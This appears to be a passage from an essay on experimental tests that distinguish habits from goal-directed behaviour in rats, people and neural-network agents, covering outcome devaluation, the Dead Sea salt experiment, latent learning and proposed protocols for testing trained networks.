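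chance of a pellet with a press − chance without = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that animals typically press a lever less under contingency degradation, which suggests that they keep track of what their pressing causes.

Relying on this test alone would be risky because the animal learns during it. A strict law of effect predicts no decline in pressing, since presses are still followed by pellets. But if a Q-learning program stores one value for pressing and another for waiting, the value for waiting will rise to match the value for pressing. The program will then press less too, even though it never stored the fact that the lever gives pellets. The devaluation test avoids this problem by keeping the new information separate from the action.

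Manusky and colleagues used a harsher version. The drink came by itself every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock, so a mouse got the most drinks by not pressing. Over an hour, the mice with two days of training cut down their pressing, while those with seven days pressed more and so got fewer drinks. The difference was still there the next day in a test without drinks. This fits the devaluation result, but a stronger cached value that takes longer to unlearn could produce the same pattern.

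### Attempts to create habits in people

If overtraining turns a rat's actions into habits, it should do the same in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find this effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After filling up on one of the snacks, those who had trained for three days kept pressing keys for it more than those who had trained for one day.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce such an effect, two of them with Tricomi's own task. In one of the others, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and another practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that no more shocks would come there. For the test, they secretly switched off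 the remaining shocks as well. A creature of habit would have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but longer practice did not make people more likely to do this.

Thirty-three trials is little training compared with what an overtrained rat receives, but the two experiments with Tricomi's task are harder to dismiss. De Wit and colleagues recruited at least 24 people per group, which gave them about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. They argue that if patients with compulsive disorders fail devaluation tests whose results don't depend on the amount of training, the failures may come from weak goal-directed control and not from unusually strong habits.

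Two later studies also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but the researchers drew a different conclusion. Many people in both groups hardly responded to the devaluation, and the researchers suggested that one day had already been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants who had eaten their fill knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test. They could save it for later, or press because they thought the aim was to get a high score. Pressing for either reason would be goal-directed, but an experimenter would have recorded it as habit.

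To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After one or three days of training, their 107 participants learned that one of the two would now cost them money. This time 71 people clearly changed what they worked for. The other 36 changed less, though most of them still shifted in the right direction. If anything, longer training made people more sensitive to the change in value. Of the 52 people who trained for three days, 40 clearly changed what they worked for, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

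People who still rated the devalued item as relatively pleasant also tended to change their behaviour less. The correlation was 0.32, and the researchers found weaker correlations (0.20 and 0.28) when they reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. All three are modest and come from unplanned analyses, and the researchers' original prediction, that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, was wrong. So the finding doesn't rule out that some people in the earlier studies had formed a habit.

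But it does show why checking the average isn't enough. In the snack studies, the average rating of the devalued food fell, though some participants may have liked it as much as ever. We can call a particular person's behaviour a habit only if we know that the outcome lost its value for that person, and the same applies to a particular rat or trained network.

### Planners that fail the test

An animal can press a lever for reasons other than habit, even after the outcome has lost its value. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They gave half of the rats lithium chloride, which causes illness, right after a session with the sugar water. The other half got it six hours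 later, when the illness would not put them off the sugar water.

In an extinction test the next day, the rats that had been ill straight away did less of the second action but just as much of the first. When the sugar water returned, they did less of both. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again before the test was enough to reduce the first action. This is an example of incentive learning, in which an animal learns by experience how good something is in its present state. An experimenter who had measured only the first action, before the rats tasted the sugar water again, would have seen what looked like a habit.

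A planner might also conclude that the bad news doesn't apply. Suppose a rat falls ill from pellets in a feeding cage and thinks there is only a 20% chance that the pellets in the lever box are bad too. If a good pellet is worth 1 and a bad one −1, it expects a pellet from the lever to be worth

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6

With the discount rate of 0.9 from the earlier examples, a press is worth 0.54, so the rat presses. This looks like habit, but the rat is planning and has got the context wrong. The extinction test gives it no pellets to correct the mistake. To reveal the mistake, the experimenter has to offer the rat pellets in the lever box. Offering them in the feeding cage would not work, because the rat is sure that those pellets are bad.

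Some experimenters devalue the food in the lever box. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats went through five rounds in which illness followed one food and a harmless injection followed the other. The first round took place in a separate room, and the other four in the usual box with the levers withdrawn. This makes rats less likely to treat the pellets as bad only in some other place. Testing in a new box would not solve the problem because, as Bouton points out, habits also weaken when the surroundings change.

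### A protocol for an artificial agent

Researchers have also used this procedure on simulated agents. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. After training, the researchers changed the food's reward to −1 to represent poisoning. This is easy in a small program that has an entry for the food's value, but a large network may have no such entry, so researchers would have to convey the change in some other way.

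A version for a trained network could go as follows:

1. Train several copies of the agent from different random starting weights. One lever gives a pellet and the other gives sugar water, each with a reward of 1. A nut sometimes arrives for free, also with a reward of 1. For half of the copies, swap the levers.
2. Freeze the weights and record how often each copy chooses each lever.
3. Take the levers away and lower the value of the pellets. For a control group of copies, lower the value of the nuts instead.
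4. Freeze the weights again if step 3 changed them, bring back the levers, withhold all food and drink, and record the choices.
5. Put a pellet in front of each copy, in the room with the levers, and see whether it eats it.

Freezing a network's weights serves most of the purpose that extinction serves with a rat, because presses can no longer train the network. But a network with a memory can still learn from recent events, as the networks in the two-step task did, so the test must still withhold the food and drink. Even then, a network that has never encountered a broken lever may start to behave oddly after a few presses that deliver nothing. It is safer to count only its first choice, then restore its memory to its state after step 3 and let it choose again.

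How to interpret a failure depends on how the network learned the new value in step 3. The simplest method is to include each food's current value in the network's observations and change the pellet's value from 1 to −1. If these values never varied in training, the network was never rewarded for using them, so ignoring them now is almost no evidence about whether it represents pellets as the result of pressing. If they varied often, ignoring them is much stronger evidence that it does not. But a network trained this way may pass just by following a memorised rule, such as "when this number is low, press the right lever". Showing the network that the outcomes have been swapped, as with the hatches earlier, would help distinguish such a rule from planning.

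In another version of the test, the network has to remember that the pellets have lost their value. Before it reaches the levers, it spends time in a side room where eating a pellet is followed by a reward of −1, which it can observe. If it still presses for pellets afterward, it may be acting from habit, but it may also have forgotten what happened or treated the side room as a separate place with its own rules. Varying the delay before it reaches the levers would help test for forgetting. Giving it the penalized pellets in the lever room, with the levers hidden, would help test whether the change of room was the reason.

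The remaining method is to retrain the network on the pellet alone. The experimenter repeatedly puts a pellet in front of it and gives a reward of −1 for eating, until it stops. If the network then fails the test, it may have learned only not to eat pellets placed in front of it, which is a new response and not necessarily a new value. A pass is ambiguous too, because the same weights control eating and pressing. An update that discourages eating pellets might also discourage pressing the pellet lever, without any prediction linking the two. The control copies, which get similar retraining with nuts, help to detect a general side effect but can't rule out one specific to pellets.

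All three cases share a further complication that has no close counterpart in experiments with nauseated rats. A reward of −1 makes pellets bad only for an agent that has some reason to avoid a low reward. Even if Turner is right that trained policies generally won't pursue reward itself, the network may still pursue pellets. It could correctly predict that pellets now bring a reward of −1 and press for them anyway, because pellets are its goal. It would then appear to be acting out of habit, as some of the snack-eating participants may have. Step 5 is partly meant to detect this. If the network still eats the pellet, the devaluation has failed, and we can't tell from its pressing whether it has a habit.

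### Scoring the choices

Suppose the copies whose pellets lost their value make 120 choices in step 4, and choose sugar water 90 times and pellets 30 times. A simple score is the difference divided by the total:

(90 − 30) / 120 = 0.5

A score of 1 means the agents always chose the outcome that kept its value, 0 means they chose both equally, and −1 means they always chose the devalued one. Researchers use several such scores, which are easy to confuse. Manusky and colleagues divide the presses for the devalued outcome by all presses, which here gives 30 / 120 = 0.25. On their scale, 0.5 means no sensitivity to the devaluation.

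A score of 0.5 has to be compared with the choices from step 2. The devaluation had no effect if the agents already preferred sugar water by 90 to 30, but a large effect if they started at 60 to 60. Suppose they started at 60 to 60, and the control copies, whose nuts lost their value, now choose sugar water 63 times and pellets 57 times, for a score of 0.05. Then about 0.45 of the original score is specific to devaluing the pellets, and the other 0.05 may be chance or a side effect of the procedure.

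The total can also hide differences between copies. If ten copies make 12 choices each, a total of 90 to 30 could mean that every copy chose sugar water nine times. It could also mean that five copies chose it every time, while the other five ignored the devaluation and chose each lever six times. An assessor should therefore report each copy's score alongside its result in step 5, and treat the copies, not the 120 choices, as the independent evidence.

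### A pass with a rewarded outcome

If an agent scores well, stops eating pellets and differs from its controls, its pressing depends on what a pellet is currently worth to it. A stored value for the lever can't explain that. But pellets earned reward throughout training, so it isn't surprising that the agent values them and that the experimenter can lower that value. The test doesn't show that the agent could come to value something training never rewarded, such as the lamp in the corner. It also doesn't show whether the agent wanted pellets for themselves or for the reward that came with them, since lowering the reward could make either kind of agent pursue pellets less, depending on how it learned of the change.

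Devaluation is also of little use for the lamp itself. If the agent never sought the light, lowering the light's value cannot make the agent seek it less. The experimenter has to raise the light's value instead, by giving the agent a reason to want it.

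## Giving value to an outcome that was never rewarded

An experimenter can give a rat a reason to want something by changing the state of its body. Rats find very salty water disgusting unless they are short of sodium, in which case they drink it eagerly. Laboratory rats rarely run short, so an experimenter can teach a rat what predicts salt while it has no use for salt, then create the need. If the rat then goes for the salt before tasting any in its new state, past reward can't explain why.

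### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran such a test with 12 female rats. They fitted each rat with a tube that squirted liquid into its mouth, because rats seldom drink very salty water by choice. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of one wall while a sound played, and a squirt of 9% salt water followed, about three times as salty as seawater. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water. Nothing followed a control lever.

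The squirt arrived whatever the rats did, and pressing a lever had no effect. Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, rather than learning what its own actions cause.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. The researchers then injected the rats overnight with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium loss, a state they had presumably never been in.

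The next day the levers appeared without any squirts. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went up to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever appeared.

The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made levers attractive in general. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat another lever as attractive. Over 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they like a taste, although no salt had reached their mouths.

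Later that day the researchers gave the rats the salt squirts again, and the rats now mostly showed signs of liking them. Tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. Overnight the rats drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with under 3 ml in their normal state, which confirms that the drugs had worked. Five days after the test, with their sodium back to normal, the rats had lost most of their interest in the lever. They had been drinking the weaker solution in the meantime, so this reversal is harder to interpret than the result on the first day.

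Cached values cannot produce this behaviour, because the salt lever's low stored value would have kept the rats away until they tasted salt again. Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted saltiness in particular, because needing sodium would not give them a reason to approach a lever they associated only with something unpleasant.

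Furosemide, one of the two drugs, makes animals lose water as well as sodium. The rats may therefore have been thirsty and drawn to anything that had come with liquid. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005) used a design that avoids this problem. Its rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in an adjacent one, on alternate days. With both liquids gone, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. Swapping the two groups' deprivation states also swapped their preferences. Thirst alone would not explain a preference for the salt compartment, because both compartments had held liquid.

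In both experiments, rats were attracted to something associated with an outcome they previously had no reason to want, but neither experiment shows that they acted in order to get that outcome. Chewing the lever never produced salt, and Dayan and Berridge think rats would probably respond to such levers the same way even if this brought them less sugar or more of the disgusting salt. A rat in Stouffer and White's experiment may have gone to the compartment to look for salt, or because the compartment itself had become attractive, as the lever did. The results meet the desire half of the definition of goal-directed action much better than the belief half.

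### Sugar water for thirsty rats

The result is usually different for actions that rats have learned to perform for an outcome. In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without giving either reward. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that the rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had previously consumed both the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience showed no preference.

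Lopez and colleagues tested the same idea by removing a need. For six days, 32 rats alternated between being thirsty and having free access to water. Half tasted a flavoured drink on their thirsty days, and the others tasted it on their days with free water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Finally, half of each group had free access to water before an extinction test. The table gives their lever presses in the test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

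| When the rat first tasted the drink | Tested thirsty | Tested after free access to water |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Only the rats in the bottom right cell pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the cell above were also no longer thirsty, but they had never had the drink when they weren't thirsty, and they pressed as much as they had in training.

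These rats might not have known what pressing was for. In a further experiment, 24 rats learned two actions for two different drinks, having tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. In the last training session, they performed both actions about six times a minute. After free access to water, they performed the action that had earned the drink tasted while not thirsty less often. To do this, they had to know which action produced which drink. The inexperienced rats lacked information about how good the drink would be in their new state.

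Lopez and colleagues also describe an experiment much like the salt experiment, but with an action added. Other researchers trained rats in a hot environment to avoid a heat lamp, then tested them in the cold, where the heat should have been welcome. The rats kept avoiding the lamp unless they had already felt its heat in the cold. Both salt and the lamp changed from unpleasant to useful, but only the rats in the salt experiment changed their behaviour without first sampling the outcome under the new conditions.

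### The lever and the flap

Bernard Balleine's 1992 hunger experiments offer a clue to the difference. To eat, his rats had to learn to press a lever and then push open the flap of the food tray. As Byrnes (2024) points out in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not go through the flap, while rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Neither group had eaten this food at its new level of hunger before. Opening the flap therefore depended on how hungry the rats were during the test, while pressing the lever depended on how hungry they had been in training.

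The flap may simply have smelled of food, but a more careful study in 1995 confirmed the pattern. Experience of the food in the new state mattered only slightly for the action just before eating and more for the earlier one. Similarly, in the previous section's sugar-water experiment, rats that had been ill reduced the second of two actions before they reduced the first.

Even when the outcome is salt, rats sometimes still need experience. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, which Byrnes describes in simplified form, rats could reach salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door and the water door opened by itself. For the others it was the reverse. When the researchers made all the rats crave salt and shut both doors, the two groups pressed equally often, so it made no difference whether pressing had opened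 the salt door. Rats pressed more if they had tasted more salt water in training.

The other group shows that the first group's lever pressing wasn't goal-directed. A need for salt seems to have made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, and the lever was the obvious thing to press. An experimenter with only the first group could easily have called the pressing goal-directed, because the rats were salt-deprived and the lever used to give them salt.

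### Explanations for the difference

To explain the salt result, Dayan and Berridge propose that the lever makes the rat predict a salty sensation, and that the rat's brain values that sensation according to the current state of its body. They call this model-based because it uses the identity of the predicted outcome, though it could be far simpler than planning a series of actions. It may not need the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, since rats still changed how they responded to what they had learned about salt after surgeons removed theirs.

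To look for brain activity behind the change, Robinson and Berridge divided another 21 rats among four conditions. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, a marker of recent activity was about 17 times higher than normal when salt-deprived rats saw the salt lever. Salt deprivation without the lever had smaller effects, in fewer regions. The exact figures should not be given much weight because there were so few rats per condition. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, which other researchers have linked to predicting value, was not statistically reliable.

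Signals can also lose value this quickly. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a signal for food caused less dopamine release after rats had eaten their fill, even though they had not experienced the signal and food together since. This is weaker evidence than the salt result, because every rat has been full before and could have learned what food is worth in that state.

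Dayan and Berridge admit that nobody has worked out the full computation. An earlier attempt, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), adjusts a signal's stored value using a number, κ, that represents the state of the body. In one version, the adjusted value is the stored value plus the natural logarithm of κ. If the salt lever has a stored value of −1, its adjusted value is −1 when κ is 1 and about +1 when κ is 7.4. This reproduces the reversal but doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever and not for other levers that predict something unpleasant.

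Dickinson and Balleine think two systems are involved. In one, the body's needs directly affect how an animal responds to signals. In the other, an animal acts to get an outcome based on the value it has assigned to that outcome through incentive learning. Dayan and Berridge mention some support for this division. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how strongly a signal motivates an animal, but they don't prevent incentive learning.

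Byrnes retells an example from Dickinson's own life. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. He had already acquired an aversion to watermelon when he set off, but it had not affected his plan to get some.

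Byrnes explains this with two kinds of learned prediction. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, given what the animal is doing and planning. The second is a set of narrow predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these narrow predictions with the body's current state. If sodium is low and salt is on its way, they signal that whatever the animal is considering is a good idea.

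There is good evidence for circuits of this kind. According to the review *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons*, switching on one group of neurons in the hindbrain makes mice consume more sodium, and silencing them reduces sodium-depleted mice's preference for very salty solutions. These results don't show that the circuits use learned predictions in the way Byrnes describes.

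On Byrnes's account, the narrow predictions fade quickly if there is a delay or distraction before the outcome. The general estimate reaches much further ahead, but an animal has to learn it from experience. The salt squirt came as the lever withdrew, so the lever could trigger the narrow prediction. A rat that presses a lever for sugar water still has to walk to the tray and open the flap, so it relies on the general estimate when it presses. That estimate can't reflect what the drink is worth to a thirsty rat until the rat has drunk it while thirsty. At the flap, the drink is close enough for the narrow prediction to take over.

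In January 2026 Byrnes added that this was too simple, at least for people. After an experience like Dickinson's, just thinking of watermelon can make someone nauseous, so some bodily predictions must extend further ahead than the account allows. He also suggested that the salt rats may have learned more than anyone intended, by sometimes eating slightly salty food when they were slightly short of sodium and generalising from that. Something similar seems to have happened with sugar water. When experimenters used a weaker solution, thirsty rats favoured it even though they had never drunk it while thirsty, perhaps because it tasted much like the water they had drunk all their lives.

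*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), an earlier essay by Byrnes, treated the rats' approach to the lever as a plan to get salt. Byrnes has since marked the essay as deprecated and pointed out in corrections that nibbling the lever was pointless, since the lever did nothing. This weakens the case that the rats were pursuing a goal, but the sudden change in value is just as hard to explain by past reward.

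It is also possible that the two kinds of rat know the same things. Dayan and Berridge discuss a proposal that a rat's planning system can estimate the new value of sugar water straight away, but the estimate is uncertain because the state is new. Under this proposal, a more certain habit controls lever pressing until tasting the drink removes the uncertainty.

### Experiments that could separate them

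Delay and the need to act varied together in these studies. The salt squirt was immediate and required no action, while the sugar water came later and required one. An experimenter could vary delay and the need to act separately.

If the salt lever still signaled the squirt, but the squirt came 20 seconds after the lever withdrew, Byrnes would expect salt-deprived rats to be much less attracted to the lever. Dickinson and Balleine's distinction between signals and actions gives no reason to expect this, except that animals learn less well when there is a delay. Dayan and Berridge leave open whether the process they describe can work across such a delay.

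Suppose a rat can push a pole left for an immediate squirt of salt or right for an immediate squirt of water. An attraction to the pole cannot favour one direction over the other. If rats that have never been short of sodium push left on their first attempt after the injection, they have used their knowledge of what each push does. Byrnes's account suggests that they might, because the salt follows the push at once. Dickinson and Balleine would expect no preference until the rats had tasted the salt in their new state. If uncertainty is the real obstacle, rats should be more likely to push left before they have had time to form a habit.

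The flap results are the closest we have to this experiment so far, and they fit Byrnes's account well. But a flap with food behind it also signals food, so a hungry rat may push through simply because it is drawn to the flap.

### Where a machine could get a new value

The new value of salt depended on what the rats had inherited. The review *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* quotes the physiologist Derek Denton's point that large parts of the planet have very little sodium, which gives animals that are good at getting salt a great advantage. No rat in the experiment had ever benefited from very salty water, but many of their ancestors presumably had. A program that starts from random weights has no such inheritance, so its designer has to supply a substitute or its training has to produce one.

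In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a simulated body, with a target level for quantities such as energy, water and sodium. Reward depends on whether an event brings the body closer to its targets:

reward = distance from target before − distance from target after

Suppose the target for sodium is 10 and a squirt of salt water adds 3. For an agent already at 10, the distance from the target goes from 0 to 3, so the reward is 0 − 3 = −3. For an agent whose sodium has fallen to 4, the distance goes from 6 to 3, so the reward is 6 − 3 = 3.

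Even with this formula, the agent may not behave like the salt rats. If the training program calculates the reward and sends the agent only the result, an agent with cached values has received −3 each time the salt lever appeared, and will keep avoiding the lever until it tastes salt while short of sodium. If the agent can apply the formula to outcomes it has only predicted, it can work out that the next squirt is worth 3 and approach the lever straight away. Byrnes's 2020 essay draws the same distinction between agents that learn about reward only by receiving it and agents that can work out what reward a hypothetical event would bring.

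Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler mechanism that doesn't require the agent to look ahead. The agent learns a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies each one by its current need:

value of a lever = (need for salt × expected salt) + (need for sugar × expected sugar)

If a lever's expected salt is 0.9 and a fall in sodium raises the need for salt from −1 to 1, the lever's value rises from −0.9 to 0.9 without the agent relearning anything. In a simulation of the salt experiment, this agent immediately switched to approaching the salt lever, but an ordinary cached-value learner did not.

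Millidge and colleagues describe their method as a compressed successor representation, which covers only the types of reward that matter to the agent. In a grid of 36 squares with three types of reward, it stores 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for the full version. The compressed version will fail for any outcome the designer left out. In the salt simulation, they assumed that the agent could sense salt and had a built-in component for tracking it. They showed that such a component is enough to reproduce the rats' behaviour, but not that an agent could learn one.

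### A need that was always zero

Suppose instead that a designer trains an ordinary network with three extra inputs, labelled hunger, thirst and sodium need. Hunger and thirst vary during training, but the sodium input is always 0. A negative reward follows every squirt of salt. After training, an experimenter sets the sodium input to 1.

The network has learned nothing about this input. In the usual training methods, the change to a weight that carries an input is proportional to that input:

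change in weight = step size × error signal × input = step size × error signal × 0 = 0

The weights attached to the sodium input therefore still have their random starting values, so nothing inside the network connects the input with salt, even though the designer calls it a need for sodium. Switching it on might favour the salt lever in one copy of the network, and in another favour the sugar lever or make the agent stand still. Many copies would probably keep avoiding salt, because the input's random effect would have to overcome an avoidance that training reinforced. If the training method shrinks weights that aren't useful, the input may have almost no effect.

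The result could be different if the network had learned a general rule from other needs. Suppose it observes how much energy, water and sodium each outcome contains, and uses the same weights to compare each need with the matching content. From hunger and thirst, it could learn that an outcome is good when it contains what the body lacks. The same weights would then give salt a positive value the first time the input for sodium need came on. A network with separate weights for each need could learn to handle hunger and thirst equally well without learning anything it could apply to sodium. An input given in words is another case, because the network may have learned what the words mean from other uses.

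An assessor can check which of these has happened:

1. Train several copies from different random starting weights, with the sodium input at 0 throughout. Add a dummy input that is also always 0 and has no meaning.
2. Freeze the weights. Switch on the sodium input, withhold all squirts, and record whether each copy first approaches the salt lever, the sugar lever or the lever that predicts nothing.
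3. Restore each copy's memory and repeat the test with the dummy input switched on instead.

If the copies go to the salt lever when the sodium input is on but not when the dummy input is on, something is giving salt its new value. The assessor can look for a built-in component or a rule learned from other needs. If the copies behave differently from one another, or respond to the dummy input as they do to the sodium input, the response is arbitrary.

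Testing one copy of the agent is not enough, because an agent that picks among three levers at random has a one in three chance of picking salt. A video of it hurrying to the salt lever would look just like a video of a salt-deprived rat. The chance that five such agents would all pick salt is 1 in 243.

Even if the agents consistently preferred the salt lever, that would show only that they had come to value something that predicts salt. To find out whether they would act to get salt, the assessor could replace the levers with the pole and see which way the agents push it first.

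## Asking for an outcome the agent has seen but never sought

The salt-deprived rats already knew which lever predicted salt, but an agent may have learned much less about an outcome that never mattered to it. If the two levers come to work only when the lamp is on, a rat that never noticed what turned the lamp on will have to search for the answer, and we can't infer what it wants from its wandering. So before asking whether an agent would pursue an unrewarded outcome, an assessor should check that it knows how to bring that outcome about. The assessor can do this by giving the agent a reason to want the outcome and watching its first attempt.

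### Rats in a maze without food

Hugh Blodgett ran such a test in 1929. Hungry rats went once a day through a maze with six junctions, and Blodgett counted their wrong turns. Some rats found food at the end from the first day, some from the third and some from the seventh. On days when the maze had no food, the rats ate later in their home cages. The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. The others improved little before food was introduced, but their errors dropped sharply once they had found it.

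Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930, using a maze with 14 junctions and three groups of hungry rats. One group found food every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. In the error curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, the rats that never found food improved only slightly over 17 days. The rats that first found food on day 11 improved sharply on day 12, and from then on they seemed to make fewer errors than the rats that had always found food.

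A Q-learning program of the kind described earlier could not have done this. Food on day 11 would raise its estimate only for the last step of the maze. On day 12 the estimate for the step before would rise, and so on, so at one run a day the estimate at the first junction would take about two weeks to change. A rule that strengthened every turn made on day 11 would work faster, but it would strengthen that day's wrong turns too. The rats must have learned a good deal about the maze before there was any food in it.

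### Hidden rewards

The rats may have learned from a reward other than food. When a rat reached the end, the experimenter took it out of the maze. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, explains the slight improvement of the never-fed rats by saying that getting out was a small reward. If so, this reward may have taught all the rats the correct turns, and food on day 11 may only have given them a better reason to use what they had learned. The error curves fit this explanation as well as Tolman's.

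*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often overlook this. The persistent errors it lists include the claims that these experiments prove reinforcement is unnecessary for learning and that behavioural theories could not account for the results.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt used a simpler, Y-shaped maze that deals with the objection better. It had food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Their rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each day's runs, so they had no use for the food or water in the maze. After each run, the experimenters moved the rat to a cage with other rats, which was presumably a mild reward. Over seven days, each rat made two runs a day down each arm. The experimenters then made half of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first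 test run, hungry rats tended to go left and thirsty rats tended to go right.

The hidden reward was the same in both arms, so it can't explain why the rats' choice depended on what they needed. They must have learned which arm held food and which held water at a time when they wanted neither, and whether they had that knowledge is the question here. The result doesn't establish that they went left in order to eat, since a hungry rat might just be drawn to a place it associates with food, much as the salt-deprived rats were drawn to a lever.

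A later experiment by the same pair, published in 1946, had a different result. This time the rats were thirsty during training. They found water in one arm and food, which they didn't need, in the other. When the experimenters later made the rats hungry instead, the rats kept choosing the arm that had held water. One explanation is that an animal busy looking for water pays little attention to food. Another is that the rats had learned where the food was, but a strong habit of turning towards the water kept them from acting on it. An artificial agent in training is nearly always busy with some task, so it is probably more like these thirsty rats than the sated ones.

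*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a study by Karn and Munn in which rats' experience before training with food made a significant difference to how they learned once there was a reward. Of the five groups, one had no earlier experience of the maze, others only got used to being confined, and one explored for five days, with each trial ending when the rat reached the place where food would later be. Ending every trial there makes the hidden reward a bigger problem, because the rat is always taken out after reaching the same place it will later have to find in the test.

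To pass Spence and Lippitt's test, a rat needs only to remember what each arm contained. It does not need a detailed internal picture of the maze, which is what later writers took Tolman's "cognitive maps" to mean. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman meant the maps as a metaphor. A rat with a real map should be able to work out a shortcut when its usual path is blocked, and in the 1940s Tolman and colleagues reported that rats could do so. But a meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting.

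### The same test for artificial agents

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a version of these experiments for neural networks. The agent moves through a maze of small square rooms containing 20 objects and sees only a five-by-five patch of squares around itself. An instruction names one object, and the agent has to reach it. In each maze, the researchers used 15 objects as targets during training and never used the other five, though the agent passed them many times. They chose a different five for each maze.

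One kind of agent learned by reinforcement on 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms each. Some mazes came up far more often than others, and in each episode the agent had to reach five targets in turn in the same maze. The other kind learned by imitation on 100 mazes of 25 rooms each, by predicting the next move on the best route to each target. Both kinds also had to reproduce what they observed, so they could not ignore the objects that were never targets.

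After training, the researchers asked for familiar targets from new starting points and for objects that had never been targets in that maze. Both kinds of agent were much worse at reaching the objects that had never been targets. The agents did find some of these objects, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that an agent can do this just by exploring.

This is a fair test of the agent's knowledge because the never-used objects differed from maze to maze. An agent asked for a red sphere in one maze had already been trained to find red spheres in others, so it had learned to follow the instruction and to move through a maze. It had also seen this sphere often, but had never been trained to go to it in this maze.

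Throughout training, the reinforcement-learning agent received a reward whenever it reached the object named in its instruction. If it is then told to go to a sphere it was never sent to before, and does so, it is following instructions as it learned to do. Success would show that it had learned where the sphere was, but not that it had come to value the sphere.

Swapping two of the never-used objects after training and then asking for one of them could separate knowledge from lucky exploration. Suppose the sphere and a green cube trade places, and the agent is asked for the sphere. An agent that learned where the sphere used to be should head there, because it can't see the change from a distance. If the old and new positions are equally far away, an agent that is only exploring should reach each first about equally often. An agent that reaches the old position first on 30 runs out of 100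 and the new one first on 10 probably remembers something.

### Why the weights were not enough

Suppose the agent turns left at a junction on its way to a blue pyramid, and passes a red sphere soon afterwards. Reward strengthens turning left at this junction when the instruction is "blue pyramid". Learning to reproduce its observations strengthens a connection between being in a certain room and seeing a sphere. Neither kind of training changes what the agent does at the junction when the instruction is "red sphere". To use what it has learned, the network would have to infer the room from the sphere and then work out a route there, and it was never trained to do either.

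Language models have a similar weakness. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in its context (the text or experience it currently has as input), it answers the reversed question easily.

Lampinen and colleagues show the gap most clearly with made-up codes. They trained a model on 4,096 codebooks, each of which gives a replacement for every one of 40 symbols. They also trained it on exercises in using the codebooks. For some codebooks, the exercises left out certain symbols that still appeared in the codebook. The trained model could recite these codebooks correctly, and it could encode the omitted symbols when the codebook was in its context. But without the codebook in context, it scored close to zero on those symbols.

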